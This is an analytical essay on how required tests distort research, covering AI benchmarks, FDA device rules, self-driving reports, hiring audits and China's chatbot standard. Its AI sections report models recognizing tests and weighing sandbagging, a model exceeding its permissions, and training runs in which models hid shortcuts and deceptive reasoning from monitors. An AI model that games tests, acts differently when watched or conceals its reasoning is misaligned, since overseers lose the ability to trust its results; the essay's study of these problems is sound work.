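The result assumes that the developer starts with accurate beliefs about which tasks matter. The loss can never exceed B, so the formula guarantees nothing further once the fraction reaches a quarter, which happens when the developer has seen a third as many tasks as exist. The table shows how often a model with a true average of 70 would fall below a pass mark of 60, assuming 400 possible tasks and task scores that typically vary by 20 points around the model's average.

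| Tasks drawn each round | Typical error in the score | Chance that the model wrongly fails | Rounds before the guarantee runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 31% | 133 |
| 4 | 10 points | 16% | 33 |
| 16 | 5 points | 2% | 8 |
| 64 | 2.5 points | Under 0.01% | 2 |

An error of 10 points is a nuisance on a leaderboard, but it would cause a regulator that can block a release to reject about one acceptable model in six. Such a regulator would probably want at least 16 tasks. With these numbers, it could run eight rounds before the guarantee stopped holding.

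The evaluator can slow the decline by continually shifting the test towards gaps in its coverage, so that the developer's knowledge of old tasks goes out of date. Reports of failures in use, or an audit of which languages and skills the test covers, can reveal these gaps.

Truong and colleagues simulated this using the results of 48 AI models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning. They identified eight underlying skills and let the simulated evaluator test only four of them. When the evaluator never changed the test, society's loss grew over 200 rounds, and grew faster when each round revealed more tasks. When the evaluator shifted 10% or 20% of the test towards neglected areas each round, the loss peaked and then fell. The losses from leaks stayed small, at several thousandths, compared with the simulated models' value to society, which ranged from roughly 0.25 to 0.55.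 Real losses could be larger or smaller, since the simulation assumes that the developer can adjust its model to the test without engineering difficulty.

Correction is also slow in practice. HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds each year. In the simulation, publishing many tasks and seldom updating them produced the worst results, and Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks work this way. They also acknowledge that secret tests are harder for outsiders to audit.

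### Publishing the best results

Even a secret, broad and accurate test can mislead if the developer chooses which results to publish. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, and luck typically moves each score by 2 points. On average, the best score will be about 3 points too high. The effect can be much larger when the test has a pass mark. If each unsafe version has a 30% chance of passing by luck, a developer that tests five has an 83% chance of getting at least one pass.

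Developers reasonably test many versions of a model to improve it. But the score that led them to choose a version is not an independent measurement, and reporting it as one gives that version an advantage. A fresh test of the chosen version would remove that advantage.

Developers have also published little or nothing about some models. In 2025 Fortune reported that AI safety experts had criticized the short safety documents for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4. OpenAI released no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model, although the company advertised it as more capable than GPT-4o. This does not prove that the companies were hiding bad results. California now requires risk summaries, which makes it harder to publish nothing, but developers still decide what goes into them.

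### When the product recognizes the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example of a legally required test losing its meaning. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency learned that the company's engineers had written software that detected when a car was being tested for emissions and changed how it ran until the test ended. The rule was meant to direct engineering effort towards cleaner engines, but some of that effort went into the software. Because the cars ran differently on the road, their test results were a poor measure of how much they polluted.

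*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives other examples, including phones with software that boosts their performance during common benchmarks. Somebody wrote that software on purpose, but similar behaviour can also develop without anyone intending it. In one experiment, researchers wanted to keep simulated organisms from reproducing too fast, so they measured their reproduction rate at certain times and selected against the fast ones. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly during the measurements and fast the rest of the time.

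Training an AI model is also a process of selection, and a model can learn to tell tests from ordinary use in the same way. A law can punish a company for writing software like Volkswagen's, but it is harder to say what a company has done wrong if the behaviour emerged in training and its staff did not know about it.

Current models recognize many tests. Nolan (2025), in *I think you're testing me*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized when researchers were testing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported more signs of this evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

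A model can recognize a test without behaving differently. Kovařík and colleagues describe a test in which Claude 3.7 read that a high score in biology would prevent its release. In its written reasoning, the model considered giving some wrong answers, then decided that it was probably in a test of its ethics and answered correctly. That was good behaviour, but it is weak evidence of what the model would do elsewhere, because the model thought it was being tested.

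This makes even a large improvement hard to interpret. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. OpenAI built the test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, exceeded its permissions 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6 Astra may be better at respecting limits, it may have recognized the test, or both. A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

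Kovařík and colleagues examine how much evidence a clean test result provides. In their example, a company gives a coding model 1,000 tests and will release it only if it never inserts a security flaw. Before testing, there is a 50% chance that the model has a hidden tendency to insert flaws. If so, it inserts them in 1% of tasks, whether or not they are tests. A model with this tendency would pass all 1,000 tests less than once in 20,000 tries, so a pass is very reassuring.

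The table extends their example to a model that never inserts flaws in tests it recognizes.

| Share of tests the model recognizes | Tests that still provide evidence | Chance of a hidden tendency after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.004% |
| 50% | 500 | 0.7% |
| 90% | 100 | 27% |
| 99% | 10 | 47% |
| All | 0 | 50% |

Testing remains useful if the model recognizes half the tests, but the company learns almost nothing if the model recognizes 99%. Reducing recognition from 99% to 90% would add as much evidence as running ten times as many tests. A rule that specified only the number of tests would leave out the most important factor here, which is how many of them the model recognizes.

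Evaluation awareness also complicates comparisons over time. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as its predecessor on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he reads the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. His reading is plausible but unproven, because nobody knows how the two models would have scored on tests that neither could recognize as tests.

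### A penalty on what the model writes

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble, such as talk of a shortcut that would earn a good score without doing the task properly. A regulator might be tempted to set a limit on these signs, and a mistake at Google suggests what could happen if it did.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61% during training, but features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

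If the model took 100 shortcuts early in training, about 11 would be silent. A 26% increase would bring the total to 126 later in training, with about 46 of them silent. A regulator that counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty did not depend on the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. This was one small run, so it shows that the effect can happen but not how large it would be in a leading model. Kovařík and colleagues cite an earlier OpenAI experiment with a similar result, in which a model penalized for deceptive reasoning learned to hide the signs but kept the behaviour.

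Even at the end of Google's run, the model's written reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. Written reasoning is a useful sign mainly because developers don't train against it, and a legal limit on what models may write would give them a reason to start.

Developers may be able to reduce the cheating itself. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Given Google's accident, such a finding is most convincing when investigators check the finished work for shortcuts rather than rely on what the model wrote about them.

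### What customers notice

Some may argue that the market will correct this, because customers abandon a model that does well only on tests. There is some evidence that customers notice. *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026), published the day after Google unveiled the model, reported complaints that it did worse in real use than its scores suggested, which Google disputed. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found that feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was mostly negative despite its high intelligence. By that account, the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants, and is very good at producing work that an AI grader would rate highly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would prioritize making its next models nicer to work with. These reactions come from people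 who chose to comment, not from a survey, but OpenAI did respond to a problem that its test scores had missed.

Customers in effect run the kind of test Truong and colleagues recommend. Each brings tasks the developer cannot know in advance, and together these tasks cover far more than any benchmark. That should encourage developers to work broadly on whatever customers can judge for themselves, such as whether the model's code runs, whether it follows instructions, how fast it is, what it costs, and how often it refuses harmless requests.

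Customers are poor judges of rare failures. If a model leaks confidential data once in 10,000 uses, someone who uses it 200 times has only a 2% chance of experiencing a leak, and may not notice it even then. Customers also can't easily see how well a model resists attack. And they may favor a model that flatters them over one that corrects them, because flattery can be more pleasant.

Volkswagen's customers could judge how their cars drove and how much fuel they used, but had no practical way to measure the exhaust. Because of this, and because most of the harm fell on other people, they had little reason to complain until the regulator discovered the software.

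## AI products that already face required tests

Developers of medical software, self-driving cars, hiring tools and public chatbots already face testing or reporting rules. These rules mostly deal with everyday harms, unlike the laws for frontier models. They have changed how some companies sell and use AI, but it is much less clear that they have changed what developers build. Nobody has compared regulated and unregulated AI projects as carefully as Budish and colleagues compared cancer trials or Rogers compared medical devices.

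The rules also differ in what happens after a bad result, which affects how much reason a developer has to respond.

| Setting | Main measure | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Medical AI, United States | Usually a comparison with a device already on sale | The developer cannot sell the product |
| Self-driving cars, California (until 2026) | How often a human took over from the car | No fixed penalty, but the figures were public |
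| Hiring software, New York City | How often the tool selects people of each sex and race | No penalty under the city's law, but possible lawsuits under others |
| Public chatbots, China | Share of answers and refusals that are acceptable | The service does not comply with the national standard |

### Medical software in the United States

The FDA regulates much diagnostic and treatment software as a medical device. Most developers use the 510(k) route, in which they show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The alternatives are the De Novo route, for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices, and premarket approval, for the riskiest devices.

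By the end of 2025, the FDA had authorized 1,430 devices that use AI, 1,376 of them (96%) through the 510(k) process, according to a *Cureus* study summarized in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Authorizations rose from 10 in the ten years after 1995 to 253 in 2024, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. The agency's September 2026 list had 1,614 entries, about 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

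This roughly fits the evidence on approval costs. A company whose software detects bleeding in brain scans can point to an earlier product that does the same, while a company whose software predicts something new has to work out with the FDA what evidence would be enough. But most new devices without AI also go through 510(k), so the 96% figure doesn't show that the route has pushed AI developers to imitate existing products.

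Radiology's large share has other likely causes. Hospitals already stored scans digitally in a common format, along with written reports that developers could use to train software. Image recognition was also one of the first AI abilities to improve quickly in the 2010s.

The FDA's list also leaves out many products. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices, but the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. A program that reads scans therefore needs authorization and appears on the list, while one that suggests treatments from a patient's notes may be sold legally without appearing there. Radiology probably makes up a smaller share of all medical AI than it does of the list.

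To get 510(k) clearance from the FDA, a developer has to show that its device is equivalent to an earlier product, but not that it benefits patients. This rule helps explain what developers have chosen to test. Only 3 of 1,357 AI devices had been tested for their effect on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

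Detecting disease is a surrogate for improving health. A program might help radiologists find 90% of small tumours instead of 80%, but patients benefit only if earlier treatment helps them, and some of the extra tumours might never have caused harm. The FDA's rule is not the only reason that trials of patient outcomes are rare, since hospitals and insurers could refuse to buy software without them.

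### Changing the software, or avoiding review

A significant change to a device's software normally requires a new submission to the FDA. Since December 2022, federal law has let developers include a "predetermined change control plan" in their application. In the plan, the developer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them and assess their risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again.

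A developer might use a plan to retrain a scan-reading program on images from a new type of scanner, but would generally need a new submission before selling the program to detect a different disease. The rule's design therefore suggests that plans will encourage improvements developers can foresee more than ones they discover once doctors start using the product, though this is a prediction rather than a measured effect.

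The exemption for decision-support software also gives developers a reason to build products that show the basis for their recommendations. One of its four conditions is that a doctor must be able to review that basis independently. A program that doesn't meet this condition needs authorization, even if it is as accurate as an exempt one. Much of this steering is intended, because a doctor who can check the reasons is more likely to catch a mistake. It could also discourage developers from building a much more accurate program that nobody could explain.

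The FDA's 2022 guidance on the exemption created a less useful incentive. Software that offered a list of options could be exempt, but the agency treated software that gave a single diagnosis or treatment recommendation as a device. A developer could therefore avoid review by displaying three options even when the evidence clearly favoured one. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, argued that the guidance went beyond the statute and held back innovation, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

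On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced that guidance with a new version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The agency will now ease enforcement for certain programs that recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency made the change without asking for public comment, and that the new text does not mention AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation.

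If the old guidance was holding back programs that give a single recommendation, they should have become more common since January. The FDA's list would be unlikely to include them, because a developer that no longer needs authorization has no reason to seek it.

### A prescribing pilot in Utah

Utah can relax a rule for one AI product at a time. Its Office of AI Policy, which the state legislature created in 2024, negotiates an agreement that changes how an existing rule applies to the product for a limited, supervised period. The agency that regulates the profession must also sign the agreement, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

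Utah's first agreement on prescriptions was with Doctronic, whose AI handles routine renewals (Utah Office of AI Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). Physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the system can renew that class by itself. After that, they review a random sample of about 10% of renewals, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

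The number of checks limits how rare an error the reviews can reliably catch. If the AI made a serious error in one renewal in 100, physicians would have an 8% chance of seeing no such errors in the first 250. If the agreement had required only 100 checks, the chance would have been 37%. If the AI made a serious error in only one renewal in 1,000, the chance of seeing none in the first 250 would be 78%.

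Reviewing a fixed number of renewals for each class of drug also favours common drugs. For a class with 500 renewals a month, Doctronic would complete the 250 checks in about two weeks. For a class with 20 a month, it would need more than a year and have to pay for physicians' time throughout. The company therefore has less reason to extend its system to rarely used drugs, even if the system would be just as safe with them.

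The rule may not be the only reason Doctronic's system is limited to routine renewals. Utah negotiates each agreement around a product a company has proposed, so the company's plans also shape the rule. The rule's effect on sales is clearer, because otherwise only licensed professionals may prescribe.

### Counting human takeovers in California

California required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report disengagements, which are times when the car's automated mode switched off, usually because a test driver took over. Permit holders logged more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV. Outsiders could rank companies by miles driven per disengagement. The state set no limit on disengagements, so any pressure to reduce them came mainly from publicity and investors.

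A company could improve its ranking by shifting test miles from cities to motorways, without improving its cars. Suppose a car needs one takeover every 5,000 miles in cities and one every 50,000 miles on motorways. If 90% of its test miles are in cities, it will average about 5,500 miles per takeover. If 90% are on motorways, the same car will average about 26,300 miles and appear nearly five times as good.

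A company could also tell its test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous. Companies no longer had to report takeovers once a car was operating under a deployment permit, which allows them to offer their service to the public. As companies moved their most reliable cars out of testing, the reports would have become less representative of the cars on the road.

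There is little evidence that companies chose easy miles for this reason. Many wanted to sell taxi rides in cities, which gave them a strong commercial reason to practise there. Because a high count carried no penalty, that reason was probably stronger than the wish for a better ranking.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave a different reason for dropping the count. It explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports included routine and precautionary takeovers and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". A company with cautious test drivers could look worse than one with reckless drivers, even if their cars were equally good. Some commenters on the proposed rules had also complained about the burden of reporting takeovers unrelated to safety.

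California's DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. Companies now report takeovers only when a malfunction or degradation prevents the automated system from driving reliably. They must also give the DMV a description of their safety case, the structured argument that their cars are safe enough for the intended use. Since July, police have been able to issue a notice when a self-driving car appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to Inside Global Tech.

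The new measure no longer penalizes routine caution, but companies have to judge what counts as a malfunction. If a car's equipment works as designed but its software misjudges a cyclist, a company might argue that nothing malfunctioned. Police notices provide a partial check because companies do not write them, though officers see only a small part of the driving. A company that tests on easy roads would probably still have fewer failures to report per mile.

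### Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

The required measure is the impact ratio:

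impact ratio = selection rate for one group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Federal guidelines use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. But the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 still complies.

Five months after the law took effect, few employers had published anything. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as an applicant might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants, and 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit.

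Employers largely decide whether the law applies to them, so these figures do not show how many broke it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could therefore use identical software, and only the one that gave its output more weight would need an audit. When Wright and colleagues contacted employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

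*New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes NYC's AI Bias Audit Law*, a commentary by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, notes that employers can stay outside the law by making sure that human managers play the main part in each decision. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether managers then examine applications more carefully, which the law's supporters might welcome, or merely approve the software's ranking, which changes only the paperwork.

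Some employers stopped using the tools even without enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. This is the best evidence that the law affected the use of AI, but it does not show that hiring became fairer, since human recruiters can discriminate too and the law does not require anyone to audit them.

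### What the published audits measured

Nearly all of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8. This may be because the tools were fair, but employers also had a reason to withhold bad results. Publishing a low ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination, while the city could fine them at most $1,500 per violation per day. In a related study, auditors said that many hiring tools had ratios below 0.8, and that some clients paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

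*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits published by November 2024. In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results can be reconciled because an audit that divides applicants by sex, by race and by both together can report more than 20 ratios. If each ratio had an independent 2% chance of being below 0.8, more than a third of such audits would contain at least one ratio below 0.8.

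Even a high ratio can be unreliable, because 83% of the audits were missing the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, giving women a ratio of 0.9, and another 30 applicants did not state their sex. If all 30 were women whom the tool had rejected, the true ratio would be 0.69. If all 30 were women whom it had selected, women would have the higher selection rate, and the ratio for men would be 0.87. Gerchick and colleagues made similar calculations for the published audits and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data resembled the others, 28% of the ratios were below 0.8.

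The law's audits also measure some tools differently from how employers use them. When software gives each applicant a score, the audit compares the share of each group that scored above the median, but an employer may interview only the top tenth. Among 100 men and 100 women, equal numbers might score above the median, for a perfect ratio of 1. But if the top 20 applicants were 15 men and 5 women, the ratio for interviews would be 0.33. A vendor could therefore improve its product's audited ratio without helping more women get interviews.

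Some audits hardly tested the software. When an employer has too little real data, the law allows its auditor to use test data, and auditors did so in 16% of the audit reports. In at least one, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores should look fair to every group, however biased the real tool is. Employers can also rely on data pooled from several companies, so an employer's audit may contain little or no information about its own applicants.

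These faults make it hard to tell whether vendors responded by building fairer tools. The law puts its duties on employers because the city has little power over software companies based elsewhere, so it affects vendors mainly through their customers' demands. An employer that can decide it is exempt, publish pooled data or withhold a bad audit has little reason to demand a fairer product. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by the city when they wrote.

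### China's question banks

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration, sets minimum scores for generative AI. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and mainly concerns services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. It supports the process providers use to register these services with the authorities.

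It lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state; discrimination; commercial violations, such as revealing trade secrets; violations of other people's rights; and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The main numerical tests are as follows.

| What assessors check | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
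| The model's answers | At least 1,000 questions, from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% free of all the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300, from a bank of 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300, from a bank of 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data, checked by people | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
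| Training data, checked by software | At least 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

The paired refusal tests prevent a developer from passing by building a chatbot that refuses every question. Such a chatbot would score perfectly on the first two tests, because it would never produce a prohibited answer, but it would fail the third. The questions a chatbot must answer include ones about China's political system, beliefs and history, so a developer cannot block every sensitive subject.

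The standard also limits how much a developer can rely on filters. It defines a model's generated content as the original output, before any other processing, so removing bad answers before users see them would not raise the score for answers. To pass, a developer has to change the model itself, perhaps by training it on examples of safe answers.

The pass mark applies to the average score across all answers, which could hide serious gaps. The bank must have at least 50 questions on each kind of prohibited political content and discrimination. If it had 2,000 questions in all, with 50 on each of these risks, a model could fail all 150 questions on three of them and still score 92.5%. A Chinese developer would still be unwise to release a chatbot that failed every question on subverting the state, even if its average score was high enough to pass.

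The standard requires monthly updates to the questions, which should make it harder to prepare for a fixed list. But it also suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. Its instructions for building the banks do not require developers to keep the questions used for improvement separate from those used for assessment. If the two overlap, a higher score may partly reflect familiarity with the questions.

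A rule on training data could change what models learn. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, a developer must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the developer may not use the source. A website with 6% prohibited material would be excluded even if a filter could remove nearly all of it, so the model would also lose the other 94%.

The standard sets no pass mark for general accuracy. Developers must use technical measures to reduce errors, and assessors check that these measures exist. This is a weaker form of the "true and accurate" requirement that Chinese officials dropped from an earlier rule. The standard treats addiction among children similarly. Services suitable for minors must let guardians set controls such as time limits, but the standard does not require measuring whether children become dependent on a service, which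 would take much longer.

The standard's list of risks does not name loss of human control or help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, the main risks that most frontier AI laws address. Some dangerous answers might count as promoting terrorism or harming national security. But the standard does not test how much a model could help an attacker or whether it would evade its developer's control. It therefore gives developers much more reason to control what a chatbot says about politics than to study what a more capable model might do on its own.

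It is hard to establish how developers have responded. The standard built on a technical document that officials published in February 2024, so companies had more than a year and a half to prepare before it took effect. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud helped draft the standard, so some of its requirements may describe what leading companies were already doing. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published an English translation, considers it unclear whether officials can enforce the stricter provisions when Chinese developers compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

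The standard is probably not why Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, since hacking is not one of the 31 named risks.

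## Rule designs that would distort research less

Developers that avoid slow tests need a different remedy from those that neglect research no test covers. Medicine has tried several remedies, and the results give some idea of how they would work in AI. Secret or changing tests make it harder to prepare for specific questions, and legal liability can sometimes replace part of a review, but neither makes a slow study worth funding.

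### Paying to validate quicker measures

A firm that pays to validate a surrogate also shortens its rivals' trials, which helps explain why the Framingham study relied on public money. The drugs that reached the market with the study's help contributed to a 50% fall in the age-adjusted death rate from heart disease between 1968 and the mid-2010s. The Federation of American Scientists also points out that a firm already selling a drug approved on the basis of an unproven surrogate gains little from a study that might discredit the surrogate. The federation cites a review of 15 validation studies that the FDA had conducted for cancer drugs, only one of which found a strong correlation with survival.

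*Proxy Praxis*, a series from the Washington think tank IFP, describes how long validation can take even when the evidence already exists. Doctors have measured bone density since the 1980s, and nearly every osteoporosis trial records it. In 2013 a group of academics set out to show that it could replace fractures as the measure of whether a drug works. They pooled data on more than 150,000 patients from 50 trials and found that drugs that raised bone density more also prevented more fractures. The FDA accepted the measure in December 2025, 12 years after the project began (FDA, 2025).

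Much of the delay came from finding the data, which belonged to many companies and had often changed hands in mergers. The group raised only about $2 million. A trial that counts fractures often costs more than $500 million, while one that measures bone density might cost less than $100 million, so a single firm with one drug could have saved about 200 times the project's whole budget. The wish to let others pay therefore can't fully explain why firms gave so little. A better reason, suggested by IFP, is that qualifying a surrogate takes longer than most firms spend developing drugs for one disease. By the time the regulator accepts the measure, the firm that paid for it may have finished its trials or left the field.

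The FDA's programme for qualifying biomarkers (biological measurements such as bone density) was supposed to speed this up. *Hurry Up and Wait* (Collins, Allen and colleagues, 2025) found that the programme had accepted 61 projects by July 2025 and qualified eight biomarkers, none of them a surrogate endpoint. Teams working on surrogates took a median of 47 months just to prepare a detailed plan after the FDA accepted their first proposal. By February 2026 the programme had qualified 11 biomarkers, and bone density was the only surrogate, according to AgencyIQ's *At Friends of Cancer Research meeting, excitement over novel cancer biomarkers*. The programme has no dedicated funding.

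Firms do pay for validation when they can own the result. Two of the five surrogates IFP found in the programme had private sponsors. Both were measures of liver stiffness, and each sponsor owned the measuring technology. An AI testing company might likewise pay to validate a test it sells, but it would then have a reason to hide signs that the test had stopped working.

A 12-year validation would be far too slow for AI. A law could reduce the delay by requiring developers to deposit their test results and later incident records in one place and in a common format. But a test that predicted harm from models trained one way could still mislead regulators about models trained another way. Fluoride revealed a similar problem with bone density in the 1990s. It raised bone density but did not reduce fractures, because it made bone more brittle as well as denser. Bone density is a good surrogate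 for drugs that change how the body breaks down and rebuilds bone, and fluoride worked differently. A public body would have to keep checking its tests and withdraw the ones that failed. The Federation of American Scientists wants Congress to give the FDA explicit power to do this with surrogates.

### Provisional approval with a duty to follow up

Provisional approval lets a firm earn money while a long study continues, so waiting for the final outcome uses up less of its protected time. ICER, a research institute that assesses the value of treatments, says accelerated approval gave small drug companies a workable way to earn revenue sooner.

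Once a drug is on sale, however, its confirmatory trial often falls behind schedule. In 2022 federal inspectors found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had missed their original completion dates. Under FDA regulations, these trials were supposed to be under way at approval, but an agency official quoted in RAPS's *FDA and industry support fixes to accelerated approval* said the agency could not refuse a drug that met every other condition.

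Congress changed this in December 2022. The FDA can now require a firm to start its confirmatory trial before approval, firms must report progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and the agency can withdraw a failed drug more quickly. Of the 11 new drugs that received accelerated approval in 2023, all but one, a vaccine for a tropical disease, had a confirmatory trial under way or finished, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes*.

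Starting the confirmatory trial early should help, because once patients can get the drug from their doctor, they have little reason to join a trial and risk receiving the comparison treatment. Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports that, in FDA data on cancer drugs, conversion to full approval took an average of three years when the trial was already running at approval and 4.9 years when it started later. This seems to support an early start, but the count begins at approval, so a trial with a head start would finish sooner even if it ran no faster.

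Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* covers all 344 accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2024, counting each use of a drug separately. The FDA had converted 54% to full approval, firms had withdrawn 13%, and 32% were still awaiting a decision. Conversions and withdrawals both became faster in the analysis, but some of the speedup is a result of the cutoff date, because a drug approved in 2021 could count as resolved only if the decision came within four years. It is too early to tell how much the 2022 law has shortened the wait.

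A drug can also stay approved for a use long after the confirmatory trial fails. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) describes a study of four cancer drug uses that lost approval between 1 and 47 months after the first public report that the confirmatory trial had failed. All four drugs stayed on sale for other uses, so doctors could still prescribe them.

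In AI, a regulator could allow a limited release and require the developer to monitor how the model behaves. In some ways this would be easier than following patients, because a developer that runs a model on its own computers can record the model's actions and restrict or withdraw it within hours. To avoid a 47-month delay, the permission could expire on a fixed date unless the developer produced the evidence, so that the developer would bear the consequences of a late study.

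The remedy would fail for irreversible harms and for models whose weights anyone can download. It would also need a rule for developers that replace a model before finishing its study. Biogen ended its confirmatory trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab when it decided to stop selling the drug. An AI developer that replaces its model every few months could abandon one study after another in the same way. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the developer to continue the unfinished study with each new version, though the results would then describe a mixture of versions.

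### Subsidies that rise with the delay

Budish and colleagues also consider paying firms to do slow research. In their Proposition 8, a government has a fixed budget and can vary its subsidy only by a project's commercialization lag. Under their assumptions, it does the most good by giving larger subsidies to projects with longer lags.

An invented example illustrates both reasons. There are 100 possible drugs with a 3-year lag and 100 with a 15-year lag. Each costs $1 billion to bring to market, and the drugs' yearly profits in each group are spread evenly between zero and $500 million. Patents, discounting and the ratio of social value to profit are the same as in the earlier examples with patient firms. The government offers $100 million to every project that goes ahead.

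| | 3-year lag | 15-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit a drug needs without the subsidy | $100m | $477m |
| Yearly profit it needs with the subsidy | $90m | $429m |
| Projects that collect the subsidy | 82 | 14 |
| Projects that go ahead only because of it | 2 | About 10 |
| Government spending per extra project | $4.1bn | $0.15bn |
| Value to society of a drug that only just goes ahead | $3.1bn | $8.0bn |

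Most of the government's money for quick projects goes to firms that would have developed their drugs anyway. The government wastes less on slow projects because few of them are profitable without help. The additional drugs it gets from slow projects are also more valuable. A firm with only five years of patent protection left will consider a drug only if it earns a great deal in each of those years, and such a drug will usually also do a great deal of good after its patent expires.

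The example makes the policy look better than it is by assuming that drugs worth $450 million a year are as common as drugs worth $95 million. Budish and colleagues make a similar assumption, and note that their matching result for patents can fail if good ideas become scarce too quickly as the lag grows. In practice, they suggest directing subsidies to prevention and early-stage disease. Less systematic public funding has already worked in these areas, as with tamoxifen and with BCG, a treatment for early bladder cancer.

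One proposed patent reform would start the patent term at a product's first sale, and ideally give longer terms to products that took longer to test. American law partly does this. The Hatch-Waxman Act gives qualifying drugs an extra half-year of protection for each year in trials, up to five years, and biologics get 12 years of exclusive sale from the date of approval. Similar measures would do little for AI developers, whose main protection is their head start over competitors.

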